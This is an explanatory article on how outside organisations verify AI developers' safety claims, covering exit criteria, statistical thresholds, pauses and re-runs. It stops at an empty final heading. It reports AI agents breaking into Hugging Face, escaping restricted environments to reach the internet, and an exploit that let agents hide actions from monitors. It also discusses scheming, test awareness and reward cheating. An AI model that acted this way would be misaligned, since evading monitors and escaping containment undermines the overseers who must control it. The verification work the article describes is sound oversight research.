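# Independent Multi-Party Verification of Safety Claims in AI Development Programmes

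## What is being verified, and by whom

In independent verification of AI safety claims, organisations outside an AI company check what the company says about the dangers of its systems and about its own precautions. Verification is multi-party when several such organisations do the checking. The companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They publish a "system card" with most new models, occasional risk reports, and long policies on what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. In these documents a company may claim that a model cannot help a terrorist build a weapon, or that training will stay paused until some condition is met. The company holds most of the evidence, so a *verifier*, a party other than the developer that checks a claim against evidence, needs access to enough of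 it to form its own judgment.

### Stages, gates and claims

An AI development programme is all the work that takes a model from plan to use. Engineers train a large neural network on text and other data, then train it further on examples, feedback and practice tasks to shape how it behaves. They test it, add safeguards, often use it inside the company, and release it. The programme continues after release, as developers add tools and retrain the model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists such changes among the occasions for retesting.

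Training a model produces a series of *checkpoints*, versions of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at different times. A verifier needs to know which checkpoint it has. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a survey of developers' safety practices, OpenAI reported that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

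Gates separate the stages, and at each one managers decide whether work may continue. A *safety framework*, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with its "High" capability level, is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. It sets out what managers must consider. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, describes the usual procedure in two steps. First, the developer measures whether the model crosses a capability threshold, for instance by giving substantial help with biological weapons. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or for release. An *exit criterion* is a condition that the developer must show is met before a stage of work ends, a model is released or a pause lifts. A hypothetical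 example is "training resumes once the monitor has caught 95 of 100 planted violations".

A *safety claim* is a developer's statement about a model, a safeguard or its own conduct that bears on the risk of harm. The Forum's example is "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". Real claims tend to use terms defined in the developer's framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update*, for example, states that neither of two models reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement, so a reader has to look up how OpenAI defines High to understand the claim. A *plan statement* is a claim in a plan, published or internal, about what is the case or what the developer has done or will do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made one in September 2026 when he vowed that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems. Boise State Public Radio's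 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) shows critics comparing the company's actual programme with his words two months later.

Much of the evidence for claims about models comes from *evaluations*, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The AI Security Institute makes heavy use of "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a computer system, so that a program can score the attempt. The model runs inside a *harness*, the software that supplies tools, prompts, memory, a budget and the scoring. The Institute's harness for agents, which it calls scaffolding, consists of tools, a prompting procedure and error handling.

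A model can fail a task because its harness is poor, and the right settings depend on what the tester wants to learn. For its August update, OpenAI ran safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings, to reflect the great majority of use, and capability evaluations at maximum reasoning effort, to find an upper bound.

A *safety case* uses results like these in a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that a coding agent can run unattended inside the company because it showed no tendency to sabotage in tests and a monitor would catch it if it tried. Both reasons are safety claims, and each needs its own support.

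### Testing, verifying, auditing and certifying

Journalists and companies use "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" loosely, so readers can easily think a favourable result shows more than it does.

Testing a model produces a measurement, such as a score on the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. These results apply only to the checkpoint and harness tested. The AI Security Institute warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, because they do not mirror real use and better prompts or tools might reveal greater capabilities.

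To verify a claim, a reviewer checks whether the evidence supports a statement the developer has written, sometimes without running new tests. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it used published test results and nonpublic evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers a later Anthropic report, the reviewers judged the major claims on three dimensions, including whether the information behind each claim was adequate.

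Before a model's poor test result on a virology quiz can support the Forum's sample claim about biological weapons, someone has to show that the quiz measures what a would-be weapon builder lacks and that the score reflects the model's full ability. A verifier examines these two points.

An audit examines a company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a fixed four-week window that was not tied to any model release. An auditor may find that a company follows its own rules fully even though the rules are too weak, so a clean audit does not show that any particular claim about a model is true.

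Certifying a product means declaring that it meets a set standard. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) use the German TÜV as their model. The TÜV dates back to a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The system later grew to cover vehicles and medical devices. An inspector can pass or fail a boiler because engineers agree on what it must withstand. No such agreement exists for frontier models, so independent testing of a model provides much less assurance than TÜV certification. The Frontier Model Forum notes that even capability evaluations lack technical standards, and the AI Security Institute considers the science too immature for confident assurances that a given system is safe.

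### What outside assessment is for

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments by the function they serve in a developer's safety framework. In *confirmation*, the assessor checks the developer's own work. The assessor can rerun the same tests, examine whether the tests measure what they should, or look for gaps in the reasoning from results to conclusion, such as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. For *robustness*, outsiders use their own methods instead of the developer's, or attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. In *supplementation*, outsiders provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example biologists who design a test for internal use.

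These functions are not equally valuable to the public. Confirmation stays within the developer's framing, so it may well miss dangers the developer never thought to test for. Robustness work is more likely to catch them, and the Forum rightly holds that confidence grows when independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods, but the results of different methods are hard to compare. Supplementation is hardly verification, since the outsider helps to produce the claim.

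Some cases fall in between. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of experts who worked with a "helpful-only" model, a version that answers any request, however harmful. They tried biological scenarios they had devised and scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. This was a serious test of OpenAI's claims about novices, but OpenAI used the scores in its own assessment and drew the conclusion itself.

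The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, and that robustness work might be added as a model approaches one. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it may leave the developer to judge how close the model is. The Forum also writes from the perspective of the firms being assessed, and it describes what its members do or have considered doing rather than a standard they must meet.

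### Why outsiders check, and what the developer does better

A developer's finding that its own model is safe may be correct and still fail to persuade outsiders, because the company has an interest in the result. It gains from releasing on time, and a finding that the model has crossed a threshold costs it money and delays the release. The same interest can affect which risks the company chooses to investigate, and the AI Security Institute lists freedom from conflicts of interest in that choice as one advantage of outside evaluators.

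Honest staff also miss problems. OpenAI says it invites outsiders in partly to protect against "self-confirmation". METR's *Updates* describes a case from October 2026 that supports this. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer intends), and found several novel vulnerabilities.

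Some of the evidence behind safety claims is not public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information behind the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research relied substantially on nonpublic material, including internal test suites and a survey of how staff use the models. Readers of the report get summaries of the results and have to take the rest on trust, unless someone independent has examined the underlying material.

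However, the developer knows its system far better than any outsider, and it has the full training history and the computing power. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained the model further to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it in the worst case. Few organisations outside the major labs could match the scale of this training, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiment. Over several weeks they sent recommendations, some of which changed the final procedure. OpenAI recorded which ones it had adopted and explained why it declined the others.

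Outside evaluators also have little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model and narrowed its assessment to fit. The AI Security Institute estimates that automated tests with quality checks and a report take one to two weeks, while the most thorough work, in which full teams of experts try to break the model, can take several. A verifier on a release schedule will often have time only for automated tests, which is one good reason to check how the developer ran and interpreted its own tests instead of starting afresh.

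### The main verifiers

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and it became a separate organisation in December 2023, as TIME reported. METR tests how far models can act on their own and increasingly reviews developers' risk reports. It takes no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies give it free access to their models.

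Apollo Research specialises in scheming, where models covertly pursue aims their developers did not give them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will examine OpenAI's own alignment evaluations for gaps. SecureBio, which covers biology, tests models and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

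Two of the main verifiers are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has built up its testing team since November 2023. It tests models before and after release, publishes its evaluation software, and can draw on national security expertise that private groups lack. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers submit to its tests voluntarily. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes an arrangement in which a private firm would run jointly designed tests and developers could choose whether to share the results with the government.

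Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), describes evaluation as part of a cycle of testing and fixing that leads up to the release decision.

### From invited tests to evaluators on site

Between 2022 and 2024, outsiders tested models by invitation, and their findings were heavily qualified. METR, then called ARC Evals, examined GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. It said that to judge the model's risky capabilities reliably, it would have needed to run experiments on the final version and train the model further itself. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR called its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others a pilot of informal procedures, and asked for formal arrangements with commitments on access. In a comment on a critical post, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a member of SecureBio wrote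 that the group would like to test models before release but, without a government mandate, depended on each lab to arrange it.

The work broadened in 2025. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models and published the results. METR's review of the sabotage report, published that October, mainly examined the developer's argument rather than the model. The four-company pilot followed in early 2026.

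Demand for closer scrutiny grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outside verifiers who work inside a developer with access to internal systems and staff. The first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. By mid-October six METR employees had office space and internal access at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will analyse OpenAI's models during training. Critics found the access narrower than Altman had promised.

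Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to observe models during training, follow the decisions made about them, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). This access lets a verifier check statements about a developer's conduct, which a few days with a finished model would not allow.

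## Writing plan statements and exit criteria that can be tested

Even an embedded evaluator with wide access cannot check a statement that no evidence could prove false. Suppose a company pauses a training run because its model misbehaved, then announces that training may resume if the model's harmful-action rate is below 2%. Despite the numerical threshold, two competent verifiers could test the model and reach opposite conclusions, because the announcement omits most of what they need to decide whether the criterion is met.

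### The parts of a testable claim

The company has to name the exact system. "The model" could mean the checkpoint that misbehaved or a later, retrained one, with or without the monitor that blocks some of its actions. A dispute about Google shows why this matters. Google's safety framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it shipped a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a group that tracks such commitments, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Google at first defended the launch by saying that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further tests. It had not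 named the checkpoint, so outsiders had to guess which model Deep Think used. Gallagher takes the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the launch as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

The procedure covers which tasks the model attempts, who picks them, what the harness provides and who scores the results. Easy tasks give the model few chances to cause harm, so a developer who picks the tasks after watching the model can lower the rate without making the model safer.

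The quantity needs a numerator and a denominator. If 4 runs in 400 each contain one harmful action, and each run has about 200 actions, the rate is 1% per run but 0.005% per action. With a limit of 2% per action, a model could take a harmful action in every run and still pass. The company must also say whether an attempt counts if the monitor blocks it.

A threshold needs a reason as well as a value. If the company plans 10,000 runs a day, a 2% threshold allows 200 harmful runs a day, which might be tolerable if they are untidy file deletions in a sandbox but not if they are attacks on outside servers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to tie thresholds to consequences. The developer picks an indicator of risk, such as a capability score, and an indicator of control, such as the share of attacks a monitor catches.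 Once the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own threshold, and the developer explains why that keeps the remaining risk tolerable.

Dates matter because a test result describes the model on the day of the test, and further training changes the model. A dated criterion also shows that the company settled on 2% before it saw the results.

Finally, someone has to decide, and something has to follow if the model fails. If the criterion is silent on both, a company can treat a failed test as one consideration among many, or repeat the test until the model passes. A version of the invented criterion that a verifier could actually test might read:

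> Checkpoint 41 attempts 600 tasks in the company's internal coding harness with the action monitor on. An outside verifier draws the tasks at random from a pool the developer has not trained on. The verifier's graders mark a run as harmful if the model takes, or tries to take, any action on the attached list. Training may resume if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of harmful runs is below 2%, which allows at most six harmful runs. The verifier reports by 1 March, and the board's safety committee decides within a week. If seven or more runs are harmful, training stays paused, and the developer must change the model or its safeguards before one retest on fresh tasks.

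### Deciding whether the rate is below 2%

Suppose the verifier counts 4 harmful runs in 400, an observed rate of 1%. A company that compares this rate with the threshold will resume training. But the 400 runs are only a sample. If the model's true rate were exactly 2%, a sample of that size would still contain 4 or fewer harmful runs about 9.7% of the time, so the result does not rule out a rate of 2% with much confidence.

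A stricter decision rule uses an upper bound. For *k* failures in *n* runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound *U* is the true rate at which a result this good or better would have only a 5% chance of occurring. It solves the equation

Σ C(n, i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. For 4 failures in 400 runs, U is about 2.27%, and the model fails. With 6 in 600 the observed rate is again 1%, but U falls to about 1.96% and the model passes, because the larger sample leaves less room for luck.

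With no failures, the equation simplifies to (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). To get U below 2%, the verifier needs n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3, or at least 149 runs without a failure.

| Harmful runs | Total runs | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 0% | 1.99% | Yes |
| 3 | 400 | 0.75% | 1.93% | Yes |
| 4 | 400 | 1.00% | 2.27% | No |
| 6 | 600 | 1.00% | 1.96% | Yes |

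The choice of rule determines who bears the burden of proof. Under the upper-bound rule, the developer has to show that the rate is low. Another company could just as honestly describe its threshold as 2% but use the reverse rule, resuming unless the test shows, at the same level of confidence, that the rate is above 2%. With 400 runs, it could then resume after 13 harmful ones, an observed rate of 3.25%.

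A strict test can fail a good model through bad luck. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass the 600-run test only about 61% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.5% would pass about 97% of the time. The smaller 149-run test would fail the 0.5% model more often than not, so a developer who expects to pass should want the larger test.

The company must also fix the number of runs in advance. Otherwise it could see 4 failures in 400 runs, order 200 more, see 2 further failures and report 6 in 600. A company that allows itself to check the result at both 400 and 600 runs would pass a model with a true failure rate of exactly 2% about 6.5% of the time, which exceeds the rule's 5% limit.

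These formulas treat every run as an independent draw. If the 400 runs are really 40 tasks attempted ten times each, failures will cluster on a few tasks and the sample will carry less information. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the 400 runs are equivalent to about 143 independent ones, too few to pass even with no failures. Scoring errors can also raise the bound. If graders recognise only 80% of harmful runs, the bound for 6 failures in 600 runs rises from 1.96% to about 2.5%, and the model no longer passes.

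### Matching the evidence to the claim

To check a measured rate, a verifier needs the transcript of every run, including any crashed runs the developer left out, and the rules graders used to score them. A good score does little to support safety claims that are not about rates.

To verify a claim that a safeguard is in force, a verifier must check where it is running as well as how well it works. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI widened the monitoring of its agents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the requirement covers all reinforcement learning (in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as the company's Sol model. A monitor that catches 95% of planted violations in a test might still be switched off on half the machines.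 The verifier therefore needs a complete list of the workloads in scope, the settings on each, and some harmless violations planted without warning to see whether the alarm goes off. It also needs to know whether a model can get round the monitor. METR and Redwood Research found an exploit in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

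The evidence that staff followed a process is mostly in dated records. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if an alert indicates a likely violation of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A verifier can choose its own sample from the alert log and compare the time of each alert with the time someone cleared it or stopped the run. If staff met the limit for all 60 alerts in a random sample, the same formula as before puts the upper bound on the breach rate just under 5%. Interviews help show whether people wrote the records at the time or filled them in afterwards. These checks do not show that the 30-minute limit is short enough.

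The hardest claim to support is that something has never happened, for instance that no model has tried to disable its monitor during internal use. A search that finds nothing is only as reliable as its records and method. If the search catches each real attempt with probability d, independently of the others, the chance of missing all of m attempts is (1 − d)ᵐ. With d at 90%, the search would miss a single attempt one time in ten, but would miss all of three attempts only one time in a thousand. Finding nothing is therefore much better evidence against repeated attempts than against a single one. The search also fails completely if a person or an AI agent has deleted the logs. A developer would do better to make a claim that a verifier can test in full, such as that a search of records covering stated systems and dates found no attempts, and that the same search found 45 of 50 planted examples.

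### What ends a pause

In 2023, three years before the pauses of 2026, Alaga and Schuett proposed a five-step scheme for pausing and resuming work in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities; a developer whose model fails pauses work on it; other developers are told of the failure and pause similar work; the first developer investigates and adds precautions; and everyone resumes once safety thresholds are met. Alaga and Schuett suggested that it might make sense to set the threshold for resuming higher than the one that triggered the pause, so that the model has to pass harder and more varied tests. They thought the most promising arrangement was for all developers to hire the same auditor and need its permission to resume. But they proposed no values for the thresholds, and expected that whoever made the decision would need discretion.

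OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a pause condition. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Critics call this circular because the pause ends once OpenAI has specified what would meet a standard that OpenAI also writes.

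The charge is mostly right, though the framework contains more than that one line. It also requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is still in development, so writing a standard down would not be enough. For each safeguard, OpenAI's staff are supposed to choose a way of measuring how well it works and a score it must reach. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. But the framework gives no scores for the Critical level, and it states that its examples of safeguards are not a checklist. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of this version, advertised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice, but these amount to a list of things for the advisory group to weigh, including the baseline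 risk from other companies' models. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that the company says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor, and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the 2025 text what result would keep development halted.

In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, designated Astra the company's first Critical model. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with what its *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly strengthened protections. The company had evidently judged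 those protections sufficient. To check that judgment, a verifier would need the Critical standard that OpenAI applied and proof that the standard existed before the decision.

### The two pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it secured and attacked its research systems. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported.

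The company stated different conditions for different work. For the largest run, Help Net Security quotes it as wanting smaller-scale training and tests to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". This is close to untestable, since almost any favourable result adds to the evidence. Individual workloads had a better criterion. Engineers assessed them individually, and many had to wait until their environments met the new security requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, saying that people could not proceed with their workloads for "as long as it takes to get there". An outsider with lists of the requirements and workloads could check whether each restarted workload had met the requirements.

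The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said at the time that it would resume once it was confident additional safeguards were in place. On 23 October, it disclosed that this pause had ended too. Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models had resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

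Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own settings, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems, cut off internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. This exercise produced better evidence than a document review would have, but OpenAI's conclusion is harder to test. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, the company said it had found no way for agents to get online that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding what they did from its monitors. That could be true even if agents could still get online with some effort, or by a route the monitors would notice. A testable version would state how many attempts the agents made after the repairs, with what computing budget,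 and how many succeeded.

There was little outside confirmation. In their separate exercise against OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

Three days before training resumed, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities keep changing what the argument has to cover. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to deployment in a given context. A model in training keeps changing, so a developer would need to say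 how far it can change before the safety case expires.

Several of OpenAI's guidelines would make good exit criteria. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists keeping records of what agents did in storage that nobody can overwrite, and an alert system that automatically pauses a run. A verifier can test these by trying to alter a record, or by planting a violation and checking whether the run stops. OpenAI also recommends tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further work. To use that as a criterion, a verifier would need the threshold values and the measurement method. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use inside the company or public release.

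By November OpenAI had gone further, writing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it advances from research to internal use and from there to release. It added that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The word "may" matters to anyone checking the process, because OpenAI would break no rule stated in that sentence if the group never saw a particular decision.

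### When the parties read the same words differently

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 shows the problem with a framework that can be read in two ways. It was the first model the company classed as High in cybersecurity. For such models, the framework lists safeguards against misalignment, at a High standard, as a requirement for large-scale internal use. Gallagher reports that OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet this standard. The company called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that are also capable of long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long harmful operation without human direction. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to evaluate that capability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both concluded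 that the wording was not ambiguous.

The critics have the better reading, because the requirement itself has no such condition. OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The framework sets out the requirement in a table, and the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, refers to models that combine cyber capability with long-range autonomy. The larger problem is that, in practice, no test result can make a safeguard compulsory if the requirement depends on a capability that nobody can measure well. OpenAI could have fixed this with one sentence saying whether the safeguard is required when the measurement is missing.

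A numerical threshold does not prevent such disputes. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said in its framework that it would not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. xAI had specified a measure and a threshold but not which systems they covered.

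xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit, and here the missing part was the decision rule. On a test of 1,000 independent questions, an observed 49% has a one-sided upper bound of about 51.6%. To show with 95% confidence that a model with that score is under 50%, a tester would need roughly 6,800 questions.

### Apollo's four claims

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research offers a more ambitious set of statements to test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims that a team of six from Apollo will assess over four months, in two stages. They concern subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

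- Training did not incentivize subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claim about training covers both what happened during training and how it affected the model. Apollo can search training data and reward records for cases where a model was rewarded for deceiving its graders. It will probably find some, since models often discover ways to cheat at tasks. The parties therefore need to agree how many such cases, and of what kind, amount to an incentive. Comparing checkpoints from before and after a suspect period of training could show whether deception became more common.

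Testing whether evaluations elicit subversion produces a rate, so a plan that uses the word "strong" has to define it by the test procedure. An assessor who sees no subversion in 300 independent attempts can put an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of subversion for attempts of that kind. That bound may not hold for a cleverer attack, or for a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test.

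The claim about internal use is that something never happened, so it depends on complete logs, on the monitors that search them, and on whether subversive reasoning is detectable. If a model can plan sabotage without leaving any sign in its written reasoning or actions, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence. Apollo would do well to settle detectability early, although that claim is about what would happen if a model reasoned subversively. One way to test it is to train a copy of the model to pursue a hidden aim and count how often the monitors detect this. The result applies to the real model only if a model that developed such an aim by itself would reason in similar ways.

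OpenAI has stated these claims clearly enough that they could be shown to be false, unlike its pause conditions, but the claims still lack thresholds. Apollo will publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess, subject to limits on confidential material, so readers may learn what standard it used instead of thresholds.

### How much the frameworks commit to, and the case for loose wording

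Loose wording is common across the industry. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the whole process. The team published each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons, so others can check the grading.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between this composite and the median was widest in governance, at 75% against 20%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Some weakened their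 commitments between versions without stating a justification.

These percentages should be read with care because the team measured the frameworks against industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. It took its benchmark from an earlier paper that one of its members had helped write. It graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework, which dropped the commitment to pause when the company could not meet its safety thresholds. The study is better evidence of how little outsiders can hold companies to than of how safe the companies are.

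Developers have reasons for keeping their wording flexible. They are writing rules for capabilities that do not exist yet, and a test that seems sensible today may measure the wrong thing in a year. OpenAI's framework therefore lets the company judge thresholds on all the available evidence as well as on test scores. A fixed number also encourages gaming. Alaga and Schuett warned that developers might, intentionally or not, run tests in ways that keep results under the limit. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave a related reason for abandoning its binding commitments. In remarks that Gallagher quotes, he described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a different finding would have forced a slowdown while competitors went ahead. He did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable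 calls. The policy writer Dean Ball similarly argues that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to write good standards into law.

Gallagher accepts that lawmakers should probably not write the technical standards, but she objects to letting the companies that must meet the standards write them. She points out that in American accounting, a separate expert board writes the rules under a federal regulator. Her objection has more force now that some laws require companies to follow their own frameworks, because a vague framework requires little of them.

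The pressure that Karnofsky describes is a good reason to take the decision out of the company's hands, but not to make the wording vaguer. A company under pressure to find its model harmless will be under the same pressure to find that an ambiguous rule does not apply, as the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests. Uncertainty about the right threshold is a better argument for vague wording, but it justifies only changing the threshold between tests, not choosing one after the results are in. A developer that cannot yet say whether the limit should be 1% or 3% can still name the checkpoint, the date and the person who decides. If it wants to be able to override its own criterion, it can write that in too, with a duty to record the override and the reason before work resumes.

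## Re-running a measurement

Once a developer has fixed its checkpoint, tasks and threshold in writing, a verifier can repeat the measurement. A *re-run* is a repetition of a measurement, by the same party or another, with a stated list of what stayed fixed. Without that list, nobody can tell why two results differ, because a score depends on the model, the harness, the grader and chance.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

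A measurement has *repeatability* if the same team, using the same set-up, gets the same result again within a stated margin. It has *reproducibility* if the result holds when another team takes the measurement or when the set-up changes. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, awards badges to papers whose results others have checked. Its *Artifact Review and Badging* adapts the definition of repeatability from metrology, the science of measurement, and splits reproducibility in two. Another team has "reproduced" a result if it used the author's materials, and "replicated" it if it built its own independently. ACM swapped these two words in 2020, so older papers may use them the other way round (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020).

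A verifier first needs to know how much a score varies between identical runs, because language models pick their words partly at random. *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether assistants offer help beyond what users ask for, ran two of its 16 models three times each, and overall scores varied by less than 1.6 percentage points. A verifier whose score differs from one of these by one point has therefore found nothing unusual. Even when temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero, outputs can still differ because of how a provider batches its requests, according to NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes.

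A repeatable result can still be wrong. A grader that misses one harmful run in five will probably keep missing them however often the developer repeats the test, so another team has to check the result.

Outside checks of this kind are uncommon. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a survey of 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights, found only eight with any third-party evaluation, while 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's safety framework does not explicitly commit the company to having any evaluation replicated unless its Safety Advisory Group asks for a deeper assessment.

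### Four depths of re-run

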